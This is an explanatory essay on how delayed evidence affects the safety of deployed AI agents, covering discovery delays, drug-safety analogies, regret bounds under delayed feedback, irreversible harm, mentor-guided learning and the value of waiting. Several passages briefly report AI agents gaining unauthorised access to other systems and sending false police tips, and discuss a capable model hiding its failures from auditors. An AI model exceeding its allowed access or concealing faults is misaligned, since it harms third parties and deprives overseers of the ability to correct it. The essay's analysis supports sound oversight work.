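How long a failure goes unnoticed depends more on how people look for it than on how serious it is. Unauthorised access to another organisation's systems is worse than an agent sending questions to a chatbot, yet it took roughly 20,000 times as long to find. The comparison group made it possible to detect the slow effects, but most deployments do not have one. The refund shop could create one by sending a small random share of requests to its staff instead of the agent. It could then compare how many customers in each group come back over the following year.

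### How long drug safety problems take to appear

AI companies have published incident reports for only a few years, and each decides for itself what to look for. Drug regulation has a longer record. Manufacturers test a new drug before approval, and afterwards doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected harms to the regulator, which can add warnings or remove the drug from sale.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing et al., 2017) followed all 222 of these drugs for a median of 11.7 years. It counted a safety event when a company withdrew a drug for safety reasons, or when the FDA added its most prominent type of warning or issued a safety communication. There were 123 events affecting 71 drugs (32%). Among the affected drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.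 Events were more common among drugs the FDA had approved through its accelerated route, which often relies on early signals instead of late outcomes.

The 4.2 years include the time the regulator took to reach a decision, so doctors may have first suspected a problem much earlier. Many of the events were also new warnings about drugs that remained useful. Still, about a third of products that had passed clinical trials later needed a new safety measure, usually after several years.

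A drug stays chemically the same while evidence about it accumulates, but AI models change often. OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. If an AI system's harms took as long to establish as those of a typical affected drug, the finding would concern a version many updates old. Nobody could tell from the old record whether the current version had the same fault, so someone would have to check.

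### Failures that nobody has found yet

The table includes only failures that have been discovered. Those still hidden are likely to have the longest delays, so the table's average delay is too short.

The error can be large. Suppose that failures occur at a steady rate for a year, that each undiscovered failure has the same chance of being found every month, and that the average delay before discovery is two years. At the end of the year, people will have found only about 21% of the failures, with an average delay of 3.7 months. Someone who relied on this record would think that failures are found more than six times faster than they are. After five years, people would have found 63% of the failures, and the average delay among those would still be only 13 months.

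The drug figures show the same effect. A quarter of the 71 affected drugs had their first safety event within 2.5 years of approval. If Downing and colleagues had followed each drug for only 2.5 years, which is longer than many AI systems have been deployed, they would have found problems with about 18 drugs, or 8% of the total instead of 32%, and the longest delay they recorded would have been 2.5 years.

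Downing and colleagues could count the drugs that had no safety event because they had a complete list of approvals. Most AI deployments have no comparable list of decisions whose outcomes somebody has followed up. Anthropic came closest to having one when it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts after finding the January incident. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

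That is useful evidence about one type of failure in one company's records. Finding the four again shows that the search could recognise cases like them, although its designers already knew what those looked like. The search would miss a harmful act if the first scan passed over the transcript or Claude misjudged the act in the second. It also could not detect harms that leave no trace in a transcript, such as a student's weaker exam result.

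These cases are also a biased sample because OpenAI and Anthropic reported them themselves, and a company that looks less carefully will have fewer incidents to report. A deployment may have no known late failures because it is safe or because its owner has not checked.

None of these cases was a catastrophe. The police tip did no lasting damage, and Anthropic considers the behaviour in its cybersecurity incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to attack a computer system. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how long a much more serious failure would go unnoticed. People would probably notice a large, sudden loss faster than a false tip in a spam folder. A failure that a capable model was trying to hide could take longer to find than any in the table, where the models made no known attempt at concealment.

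Someone judging a deployment should treat the published delays as lower limits. The developer should report how many decisions have been checked, how long after each decision the check happened, and what share of known failures the check catches. The refund shop can estimate that share by planting 50 bad decisions in the records an auditor reviews. If the auditor catches 30 of them, or 60%, and also finds 60 real mistakes, the records probably contain about 100 real mistakes, including 40 the auditor missed. The true number will be higher if real mistakes are harder to spot than planted ones, which is likely when the agent has learned from an overseer who misses the same things as the auditor.

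## Calculating what a delay costs when mistakes can be undone

Once a developer has measured a delay, they can use results from online learning to estimate roughly how much loss it causes. These results apply when no decision can lose more than ρ and the owner can recover from every loss, so irreversible losses need a separate check. If we assume for now that the refund shop's overseer always scores correctly, the shop can either train nightly on her scores, with k = 100, or wait for the bank, with k = 9,100.

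### Why the cost grows with the square root of the delay

Without delay, the best achievable regret in the worst case grows in proportion to √T. This comes from a trade-off in how much the learner corrects itself after each piece of feedback. Let η be the size of these corrections, and measure losses in units of ρ. Small corrections make the learner slow to reach a good policy, which adds about 1/η to the regret. Large corrections make it overreact to individual cases, which adds about η per decision, or ηT over T decisions. The sum 1/η + ηT is smallest at η = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T.

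Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002), in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences*, found the best strategy for a fixed delay. If d further decisions pass before the feedback arrives, one runs d + 1 separate learners that take turns. In Christiano's notation, d + 1 is the latency k. With nightly scores, the first learner decides the first request of each day, the second learner decides the second request, and so on up to the hundredth. When a learner's turn comes round again, it already has the feedback on its previous decision, so no learner experiences any delay. Each makes T/k decisions and has a regret of about √(T/k), which gives a total of

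k × √(T/k) = √(kT).

The regret of the whole system is at most this total, because each learner's regret is measured against the best policy for its own share of the requests, and together those policies do at least as well as any single policy for all of them.

With nightly scores, each of the 100 learners decides 365 requests a year, and the total regret is about $191,000. If the shop waits for the bank, it needs 9,100 learners, each deciding four requests a year, and the total regret rises to about $1.8 million.

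*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) extends the method to delays that vary, as real ones do. Any learner that is not waiting for feedback makes the next decision, and a new learner starts only if all the others are waiting. In practice, nobody has to run thousands of models. *Slow Learners are Fast* (Langford, Smola and Zinkevich, 2009) shows that a single model can achieve the same rate with late feedback if it makes smaller corrections.

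No method can improve on √(kT) in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Suppose fraudsters use one trick for exactly 91 days, then switch to an unrelated one. The first notice about each trick arrives just as they abandon it, so the shop learns nothing useful about a trick while it is in use. In effect the shop plays only T/k rounds, each with k times the usual stake, and its regret is again about k × √(T/k).

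Milder versions of this pattern are common. Langford and colleagues point out that emails and search terms cluster around holidays, political events and times of day. Similar cases therefore arrive together, and the learner can respond only after the cluster has passed. They suggest shuffling the cases before training, but the shuffling has to cover a period much longer than the delay, which delays the model's updates even further.

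### Learning and drift

A more recent analysis separates the cost of learning from the cost of delay. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, number the pieces of feedback in the order in which they arrive. Let f[n] be the loss that the nth piece concerns, z[n] the model in use just before it arrives, and z[n−λ[n]] the older model that made the decision. For any fixed reference policy u,

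regret ≤ Σ ( f[n](z[n]) − f[n](u) ) + G Σ ‖z[n] − z[n−λ[n]]‖

where G limits how fast the loss can change as the model changes. The first sum is the regret of a learner without delay. The second, the *drift*, measures how far the model has moved between making a decision and receiving the feedback on it.

The drift is proportional to the size of the corrections and to the *total delay*. The total delay is the number of later decisions the model makes while waiting for feedback on each decision, summed over all decisions. The trade-off becomes 1/η + η(T + total delay), and the best regret is about √(T + total delay). With a fixed delay this again equals √(kT). A learner with late feedback has to change slowly, because every correction leaves more of the outstanding feedback out of date. The best correction size is therefore √k times smaller than without delay, or about 95 times smaller if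 the shop waits for the bank.

When only some outcomes are late, a bound based on the total delay is tighter than one based on the longest delay. Suppose bank disputes affect only the 10% of customers who paid by card, and the shop knows the outcome of all other requests overnight. The average latency is then 1,000 decisions, and the first-year bound falls from $1.8 million to about $600,000. The losses could be concentrated in card payments, though, where the shop could still lose about half of the worst conceivable amount.

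Ryabchenko and colleagues also give a version of the bound that ignores a few extremely late outcomes, at a cost of at most ρ each. If 1% of the shop's decisions never produced feedback, ignoring them would cost up to $36,500 every year. Guarantees are weaker when most delays have no upper limit. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016) proves convergence under such delays, but only in the long run and only for randomly drawn cases.

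*Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that adapts to the shape of the losses and has roughly the same regret, √(T + total delay). If the losses curve steeply around the best policy, each piece of feedback is more informative, and the regret is only about k log T. This hardly helps the shop that waits for the bank, because with all constants set to one, k log T drops below √(kT) only after about 52 years.

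### Comparison with Christiano's bound

Christiano's goal is a loss of at most about ρk√T, while the delay results give a bound of ρ√(kT) for convex losses. The two bounds are equal when k = 1, the case for which he wrote out his argument. For larger k, the second is smaller by a factor of √k, which is 10 for the shop with nightly scores.

The delay results also do not depend on how finely one counts decisions. Suppose that an analyst divides each refund decision into m smaller ones, such as checking the receipt and checking the photograph, each with a stake of ρ/m. Both k and T grow by a factor of m. Then

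- (ρ/m) × √(mk × mT) = ρ√(kT), as before;
- (ρ/m) × mk × √(mT) = √m × ρk√T.

With m = 100, Christiano's figure grows tenfold, although nothing about the shop has changed. The comparison assumes that each small step carries only a share of the stake. If a single small step can cost the full $100, ρ stays at $100 and both bounds grow.

The delay bound, as a share of the worst conceivable loss ρT, is √(k/T), the square root of the delay divided by the running time. Over a year, this is about 5% for a one-day delay and 50% for a 90-day delay. It falls to 10% once the system has run for 100 times as long as the delay, which takes 100 days with nightly scores and about 25 years with the bank's notices. More customers would not shorten this time, because a shop with 10,000 requests a day collects more data but also makes more decisions before the first notice arrives.

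The worst case is pessimistic if the requests are independent draws from a fixed pattern. Joulani and colleagues show that a delay then adds a fixed amount to the regret instead of multiplying it. *Parallel Online Learning* (2011) explains that at decision t the learner has feedback on about t − d cases, so it is only d cases behind a learner without delay. With constants set to one, the loss is about ρ(k + √T).

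The table applies the three formulas to the shop, whose worst conceivable loss in the first year is $3.65 million.

| Formula | First year, nightly scores | First year, waiting for the bank | Time until the loss is below 10%, nightly | Time until the loss is below 10%, bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's goal, ρk√T | $1.9 million (52%) | No guarantee | 27 years | Over 200,000 years |
| Delay results, worst case, ρ√(kT) | $191,000 (5%) | $1.8 million (50%) | 100 days | 25 years |
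| Delay results, unchanging random cases, ρ(k + √T) | $29,000 (1%) | $929,000 (25%) | 2 weeks | 2.6 years |

Whether the shop needs 25 years or 2.6 years therefore depends on how well past requests represent future ones. Fraudsters who adapt to the agent are closer to the worst case than ordinary customers are.

These estimates also depend on a constant factor. *Non-stationary Online Convex Optimization with Arbitrary Delays* (Wan, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proves an upper bound with a constant of 2 and a lower bound with a constant of about 0.18. The 50% could therefore be anything from 9% to 100%, and with a constant of 2 the 25 years become 100. The ratio between the two arrangements is more reliable because the constant cancels out. In the worst case, the loss from waiting for the bank is nearly ten times the loss with nightly scoring.

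### Neural networks

The proofs of these rates assume convex losses, which neural networks do not have. According to *Delayed Feedback in Online Non-Convex Optimization* (2024), without convexity, information about the loss near the current model does not reveal where the best model is. Even two functions that each have a single local minimum can have a sum with several.

However, the argument about taking turns doesn't need convexity. Joulani and colleagues assume only that some learner has a regret bound without delay, and extend that bound to delayed feedback. Ryabchenko and colleagues likewise need neither convexity nor smoothness for their split into learning and drift. So if Christiano is right that gradient descent on neural networks behaves well enough when k = 1, the result extends to larger k for models that take turns. For a single large model, it extends only if the drift stays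 small, and convexity no longer helps to prove that.

A developer can measure the drift instead. When the bank's notice about an old request arrives, the shop can run the current agent on the same request and compare its decision with the original. If the two decisions match, the drift costs nothing. If they differ on 5% of requests, the drift adds at most $5 per decision, or $182,500 a year. The actual cost will be lower, since some of the changed decisions will be improvements.

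*A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Masoudian, Zimmert and Seldin, 2022) limits the drift by setting the learning rates so that no action's probability can more than double while feedback on an earlier decision is outstanding. The learner sees only the loss of the action it chose, which is also the most the refund agent can see. With K possible actions, the regret is about √(KT) + √(dT log K), so the effects of partial feedback and delay are added rather than multiplied. For a choice between approving and refusing, partial feedback accounts for about $27,000 in the first year and the bank's delay for about $1.5 million. But the result requires feedback on every chosen action to arrive eventually, and the shop may never learn what a refusal cost.

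### Feedback about a model already replaced

Small corrections cause gradual drift, but a developer may also replace the whole model. If major updates came as often as GPT-4o's, about one every 73 days, feedback delayed by 90 days would nearly always be about a version no longer in use. The drift would then be as large as the difference between the versions.

Whether such feedback is still useful depends on what it describes. A bank's notice shows that a particular request was fraudulent, whichever version approved it, so the new model can learn from it just as well as the old one. A complaint about a long conversation or a badly structured program describes output that the new model might never have produced. Training on that complaint could be aimed at a fault the new model doesn't have, while its own faults go unnoticed for another 90 days.

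For this second kind of feedback, the developer can't count the old model's years of operation towards the 100 delays needed to get below 10%. If each new version may bring unrelated faults, the calculation starts again with every release. Some of the old model's operation can still count if the developer can show that the versions behave similarly on a large sample of old cases.

### When the world changes first

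The 25-year figure in the table also depends on one refund policy remaining the best throughout. When the best policy can change, researchers use *dynamic regret*, which compares the learner with a sequence of policies. The *path length*, P, is the total distance between consecutive policies in that sequence. If the largest possible distance between two policies is one unit and the best policy changes completely S times, P equals S.

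Wan and colleagues prove that the best achievable worst-case dynamic regret is of order √(kT(P + 1)). If the changes are evenly spaced, the relative loss is about the square root of the ratio of the delay to the time between changes, and it no longer shrinks as the system keeps running. If fraud changes completely once a year, the shop that waits for the bank can lose about 50% of the worst conceivable amount every year, and the shop with nightly scores about 5%. Staying below 10% would require a delay of less than four days.

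If the delay is longer than the time between changes, the worst-case loss is a fixed share of the maximum. Suppose fraudsters change their method every 60 days and the bank's notices take 90 days to arrive. All feedback is then about a method that nobody uses any more. Under Wan and colleagues' lower bound, the worst-case loss for any algorithm is at least 35% of the maximum, or about $1.3 million a year for the shop.

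Delays and changes of this size occur in real businesses. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (2018) describes an e-book shop that waits 90 days to judge whether a purchase succeeded, based on whether the buyer has engaged with the book. New books go on sale every day, so a recommender that waited for these outcomes would have no data on any book in its first three months. The paper proposes using an early signal instead, such as how far the buyer has read after a day.

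In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a small image-recognition network on streams of pictures whose content changed over time, and withheld the labels for a set number of steps. When the network had to match photographs to locations, its accuracy was 20.2% without delay and 11.7% with a delay of 100 steps, or 12,800 pictures. More computing power recovered only part of the loss. Twelve existing methods that also learn from the newest, unlabelled pictures did no better than training on the late labels alone.

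About half of the drop in accuracy came from the first 10 steps of delay, and almost nine-tenths from the first 50. If the loss had followed the square root of the delay, these shares would have been about a third and 70%. This was only one of four datasets, and it measured accuracy rather than regret, but the result suggests that halving a long delay may help very little. Csaba and colleagues had more success by training on the older labelled pictures that most resemble the newest unlabelled ones, which closed the gap completely in some tests. This method can only work if similar cases have occurred before, as with a Christmas rush but not a new kind of fraud.

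Predictable changes are also easier to handle in theory. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2020) proves better bounds for losses that change slowly enough to forecast. But adding forecasts alone brings a delayed learner no clear benefit, and the paper's method needs separate step sizes for acting on a forecast and for updating the model.

A good yearly total can include a very bad month. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs* (Jacobsen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore proves a bound that holds for every interval at once. The bound's main term depends on the delays within the interval, and smaller terms account for the interval's boundaries. This guarantee suits a business that could not survive a bad quarter, but Wan and colleagues' lower bound still applies. For any period shorter than the delay, the shop has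 to rely on what it knew beforehand.

### Decisions that affect later cases

Ordinary regret compares the agent with a reference policy on the same sequence of requests. But an aligned agent would have received different requests, because honest customers would have stayed and fraudsters might have gone elsewhere. Christiano's U includes such effects, so the reward must too, which increases ρ. If approving one fraudulent claim attracts 20 more, and even an aligned agent would miss a quarter of them, each of which costs $40, ρ rises from $100 to $300. Every dollar figure in the table then triples, but the percentages stay the same.

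The theory handles such effects by letting each loss depend on the last b decisions, a property called *memory*. *Dynamic Optimistic Constrained OCO with Memory via Delay Equivalence* (2026) treats memory as a form of delay. *Parameter-free Dynamic Regret* (Qiu, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) reduces both memory and delay to the problem of a learner that is penalized for changing its decisions. If the influence on each loss is spread evenly over the last b decisions, its bound is about √(bT), so effects that last 90 days raise the bound about as much as feedback that arrives 90 days late. The bound is higher if single past decisions have a strong influence.

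Two of the assumptions are doubtful for the refund shop. Joulani and colleagues' worst-case theorem requires that the delay not depend on the decision, but only an approved claim can lead to a notice from the bank. Ryabchenko and colleagues leave open how to extend their partial-feedback results to settings where losses and delays depend on earlier decisions, as they do when fraudsters respond to what the agent approves. The bounds for memory also require that a decision's influence end after b further decisions. A decision that drives a customer away for good affects sales in every later year, so b grows as large as T and the bound no longer gives a useful guarantee.

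## Checking whether damage can still be undone when the evidence arrives

The square-root bounds limit a business's total loss when it can absorb each individual loss, but they don't protect it from a single loss too large to absorb. Suppose one refund agent loses $1 on each of its 36,500 decisions in a year, while another makes 36,499 perfect decisions and one that costs $36,500. Both lose an average of $1 per decision. A shop with $20,000 in the bank and a modest daily profit survives the first agent. The second bankrupts it, so it can't earn the money back through later decisions.

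An *irreversible loss* is damage that no later good decisions can make up for. The definition has to mention later decisions because any loss is in a sense irreversible, since time runs in only one direction, as Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). The shop never gets back the $40 it lost to a fraudster, but it can earn another $40. Irreversibility is also a matter of degree. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a primary forest that farmers clear. A secondary forest may later grow there and look much the same, but its ecology will differ.

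For each serious harm, someone judging a deployment therefore has to compare the date when evidence would arrive with the last date when repair would still work. In the payroll example, the evidence came too late, because the auditor found the open page 125 days after an employee first read colleagues' salaries. The bank's notice about a disputed refund arrives while the shop can still contest the payment.

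### How standard theory assumes permanent loss away

Theorists usually describe a learning agent's situation as a set of states, where each action earns some reward and moves the agent to a new state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) explains that most guarantees for such agents rely on assumptions that rule out permanent loss. Some researchers return the agent to its starting state at intervals, and others assume that it can get from any state to any other. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) points out that an environment of the second kind contains no real danger, because the agent can recover from every mistake. Neither condition holds for the refund shop, because nobody can return it to 1 January and no series of refund decisions leads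 from bankruptcy back to solvency.

The same assumption is easier to overlook in a definition of regret that some researchers use. It compares the agent only with the best policy available from wherever the agent has ended up. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent in a trap then counts as acting optimally, because no policy could do better from there. For example, a bankrupt shop would incur no regret from the day after its bankruptcy.

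Christiano's U avoids this mistake because it includes all the later consequences of each decision. A decision that bankrupts the shop costs the whole future value of the business. If the agent can make such a decision, ρ is at least that large and the setting is not low-stakes, no matter how short the latency is.

Plaut and colleagues show why no learning method can solve this problem unaided, with an example they call "Heaven or Hell". The agent starts with two possible actions and has no way to tell them apart. One leads to Heaven, where reward is high forever, and the other to Hell, where it is low forever. If the reward per step is 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, the wrong choice loses T − 1 reward over T steps, and no algorithm can guarantee better than even odds of avoiding that loss. Feedback is immediate, so the agent knows where it is after one step, but an agent in Hell can't use that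 knowledge because no action leads out.

More exploration can make matters worse. Cohen and colleagues consider agents that eventually perform as well as possible from their current position in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because an action it has neglected might be the best. They prove that, with probability 1, any given event will then either happen or move permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so restricted that it can no longer get into danger. The proof assumes that no course of action earns nearly the maximum reward forever.

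The shop does not need an agent that can master every conceivable environment, so the theorem does not imply that the shop will be ruined. But the theorem is a reason not to rely on the standard guarantees where some errors are permanent, because many of those guarantees depend on trial and error.

### Asking before acting

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the usual sum of rewards with a product. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a car crash. The payoff μ[t] is the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe at decision t, given that none has happened before. The probability of getting through all T decisions is then

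μ[1] × μ[2] × … × μ[T].

A high average chance of avoiding catastrophe at each decision is not reassuring, because the chances multiply. An agent that avoids catastrophe with probability 99.99% at each decision has only a 2.6% chance of avoiding it throughout a year of 36,500 decisions. To raise that chance to 99%, the risk per decision would have to be below about 1 in 3.6 million.

The agent in this model never observes its payoffs, because people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It can ask a *mentor*, who shows it what she would do in the present case before it acts. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want regret to approach zero as the number of decisions, T, grows, while the agent asks about a shrinking share of them. A falling average risk per decision would not be enough.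 If that risk were 1/√T, an agent making 10,000 decisions would face a 1% risk at each one and have practically no chance of surviving them all.

The agent also has to apply advice about one case to similar cases. Plaut and colleagues assume that this becomes less reliable as the cases grow further apart. If π(x) is the mentor's action in case x, then

|μ[t](x, π(x)) − μ[t](x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

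so the extra risk of using advice about x′ in case x is at most L times the distance between them. For example, what a doctor does about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also safe for a spot of 3.1 mm.

Even with this assumption, asking rarely is not safe in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of decisions on which the agent asks shrinks to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one. The proof divides the possible cases into many sections, each with its own right action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from advice about another. Suppose that a million decisions are spread evenly over 10,000 sections, that there are two possible actions, that L is 1, and that the agent asks 1,000 questions. It learns the right action in at most a tenth of the sections and guesses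 wrongly on about 450,000 decisions. No wrong guess carries a risk above 1 in 20,000, so a reviewer would find little to object to in any one of them. Yet the agent's chance of getting through all million decisions without a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. The positive theorem requires the mentor's policy to belong to a class that is given to the algorithm in advance and that an ordinary online learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension together with cases that do not cluster too tightly. The algorithm mostly follows Hedge, a standard method that weights each candidate policy and lowers its weight when it disagrees with the mentor. To make these comparisons, the algorithm asks the mentor about some cases at random. Before acting,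 it also finds the most similar earlier case in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take, and asks the mentor if that case is too different. Hedge keeps the number of wrong actions small, and the similarity check limits the risk of each one. Total regret then falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), where n is the number of measurements that describe a case.

A business needs an agent to do more than avoid catastrophe, since an agent that did nothing might be perfectly safe. The 2025 paper therefore extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward in an environment with irreversible changes. It compares the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned on her own path from the same starting state. If the agent ends up in Hell and the mentor would have reached Heaven, the regret includes the whole difference. Plaut and colleagues split this regret into two parts, the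 harm from reaching worse states than the mentor and the harm from acting worse than she would in those states. Together the two parts are at most T + 1 times the regret in the catastrophe model, measured as a sum. Since that regret shrinks towards zero, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's.

The main practical difficulty is the number of questions, which grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) for T requests, each described by n measurements. With constants set to one, the shop's mentor would answer about 6,300 questions in the first year with two measurements per request, and about 22,600, or 62% of all requests, with ten. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a case is. They expect starting from existing records could reduce the number of questions considerably.

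Neither guarantee depends on the outcome delay, d, because the algorithms use only the mentor's advice, which arrives before the act. The guarantees hold even if the consequences take ten years to show. But the mentor must already know which actions are safe. If she has a 30% chance of ruining the shop within a year, an agent with no regret may have the same chance. The 2024 paper recommends a mentor who is almost always safe for high-stakes uses, and suggests that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

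### When the mentor learns only from late outcomes

Suppose the mentor approves one unusual supply contract a month, and it takes two years to learn whether each one was a mistake. After five years, she has seen the results of 36 contracts. If one such contract in 50 ruins a company, there is a 48% chance that she has never seen it happen, and she may then be sincerely and completely confident when she approves the next one.

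Psychologists have found the same limit on expertise in general. Kahneman and Klein concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the quality of an expert's intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and on the expert's chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler add in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience produces expertise only when feedback is immediate and accurate. A mentor who depends on late outcomes therefore has the same problem as a model that does. If the agent asks her instead of waiting for outcomes during training, she must have waited for them during her own education. When the kind of action is truly new, she faces the Heaven or Hell problem herself.

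The theorems also assume that the mentor's policy never changes. If she learns after two years that her advice was wrong, the agent still has two years of her old answers. The similarity check will not prompt it to ask again, because those cases now look familiar. Somebody has to find and remove the outdated answers.

Still, a mentor can know that an action is safe without waiting for its results. She may have tested it on a copy of the system, or know of other companies that did the same thing years ago. She also doesn't need to know which action is best. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy, in which an agent approaches the best possible reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That result covers only finitely many states and hypotheses about the world. The mentor might refuse every contract she doesn't understand, as long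 as refusing is safe. The shop can usually turn down a supplier safely, but a doctor who declines to treat a patient may also cause a permanent loss.

Near misses can provide earlier evidence. One example is a payroll page left open for a week that nobody visited. The 2025 paper suggests future work on agents that learn from bad but survivable experiences, as someone might become more careful about food after serious food poisoning.

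### Damage that compounds

Whether damage can still be undone when the evidence arrives depends on how it grows before then. If an error costs a shop $100 a day, a 90-day delay costs $9,000 and a 180-day delay costs $18,000. Other harms grow in proportion to their current size. A harm that doubles every 30 days is 8 times as large after 90 days and 64 times as large after 180.

Suppose that the payroll company's coding agents imitate the code they find, so that one faulty page becomes two after 30 days and four after 60. Engineers can repair 20 pages at the end of each month. If they discover the fault on day 90, there are eight faulty pages, which become 16 by the end of the next month, and the engineers repair them all. If they discover it on day 180, there are 64, which become 128 a month later. The engineers repair 20, and the other 108 keep doubling. Once there are more than 20 faulty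 pages, at about day 130, the agents add faulty pages faster than the engineers can repair them, although each page is as easy to repair as before. To recover after that, the engineers would have to stop the copying or repair pages much faster.

This kind of growth stops when there is nothing left to copy the fault into, but by then the fault may have reached the whole program. The harm also depends heavily on how fast the fault spreads. If the doubling time is 20 days instead of 30, the two delays multiply the harm by about 23 and 512. A developer therefore can't estimate the harm only from how long failures take to find.

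Compounding damage also raises the stake per decision, ρ, because ρ includes losses that continue until somebody repairs the damage. If discovery takes 180 days instead of 90, the faulty page causes eight times the loss. If training also waits for the discovery, the latency k doubles, and the bound for recoverable losses, ρ√(kT), rises about 11-fold. If the damage accumulated at a constant rate instead, the bound would rise 2.8-fold.

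### The value of waiting

Where repair would come too late and no mentor knows the answer, the owner can sometimes postpone the act until there is better evidence. Economists have studied such choices since 1974, when Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper, analysed irreversible decisions made before more information arrives. The usual example is a forest that its owner can clear for farming now or later. An owner who waits can still clear it next year, but clearing it now cannot be undone.

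Suppose that giving an AI system control of a company's contracts would gain 10, with a 2% chance of a permanent loss of 100. Acting now is worth 10 − 2 = 8 on average, which looks like a good bargain. If the company could first learn whether the loss would occur, it would act only in the 98% of cases where it is safe to do so. Waiting is then worth 0.98 × 10 = 9.8, less the cost of the wait. In general, with a gain G, a loss L and a probability of loss p, waiting is better if its cost is below

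p × (L − G),

which is 1.8 here. Economists call this kind of benefit *quasi-option value*.

Waiting has this benefit because the loss is permanent. If the company could later repair 80% of the loss, only 20 would be at risk, and waiting would be worth at most 0.2. Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the benefit exists even for a decision-maker who does not dislike risk and cares only about average results.

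An average can still understate the danger when a company repeats such choices. A company that accepts a 2% chance of ruin 36 times has a 48% chance of surviving, even though each choice looked worth 8. If the loss ends the business, L must include everything the business would have earned afterwards, so it may be far more than 100. If L is 1,000, acting without learning is worth −10.

Such estimates often matter more than the adjustment for the value of waiting. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified preserving more forest. But uncertainty affected the result considerably less than more ordinary questions did, such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

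### When waiting teaches nothing

The longer the outcome delay, the greater the loss from waiting. Suppose the gain of 10 would come in evenly over five years, and the company loses the part that falls within the wait. A wait of up to about 11 months is then worthwhile. If the evidence takes two years, waiting is worth only about 5.9, less than the 8 from acting at once. Waiting can also cause permanent losses. The OECD makes this point about climate policy, where postponing action avoids spending that nobody can recover but allows more warming. A hospital that waits five years for evidence on a diagnostic system may lose patients whom the system would have saved.

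Waiting may also produce no information, and then, as Fisher notes, postponing the decision gains nothing. If a year of investigation reveals only half of the harmful cases and raises no false alarms, it is worth half of 1.8, or 0.9, before subtracting the cost of the investigation.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) argues for adopting a new technology gradually at first. In its model, the technology may cause a disaster, after which some industries cannot stop using it. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident in the technology and should adopt it faster. The paper also finds that it can be better to adopt a technology more slowly when its abilities grow faster, because the possible damage grows with them.

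Their model counts the absence of visible harm as evidence of safety from the first day, which is wrong for harms that cannot appear early. Suppose a system has a 2% chance of being harmful, and harm from such a system appears at a constant rate, after four years on average. One year without visible harm then lowers the 2% to about 1.6%. If the harm cannot appear in the first two years, the probability is still 2% after that year. The waiting periods that some AI companies have adopted have the same limit, since they can reveal only harms that appear before the period ends.

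Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms appear only in real use, such as when an algorithm changes how people behave towards each other. In Gans's two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the probability of discovering this in the first period equals the scale of its use, rising from zero with no use to one with full use.

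The table applies the model to a hypothetical technology that brings a benefit of 10 per period at full scale. There is a 35% chance that it also does damage of 30 per period. The values are averages over both periods, without discounting. The laboratory test takes the whole first period and is always right.

| Source of evidence | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
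| Real use only | Adopt fully at once: 6.0 | Start at 46% of full scale: 1.0 |
| Laboratory test | Wait for the result: 6.5 | Wait for the result: 6.5 |

When evidence comes only from use and adoption is reversible, starting at once is worthwhile, even though the first period loses 0.5 on average. If adoption can't be reversed, starting at full scale is worth −1, and even the best partial start gains little. The laboratory test is worth far more when adoption is permanent, because it provides the evidence before anyone is committed.

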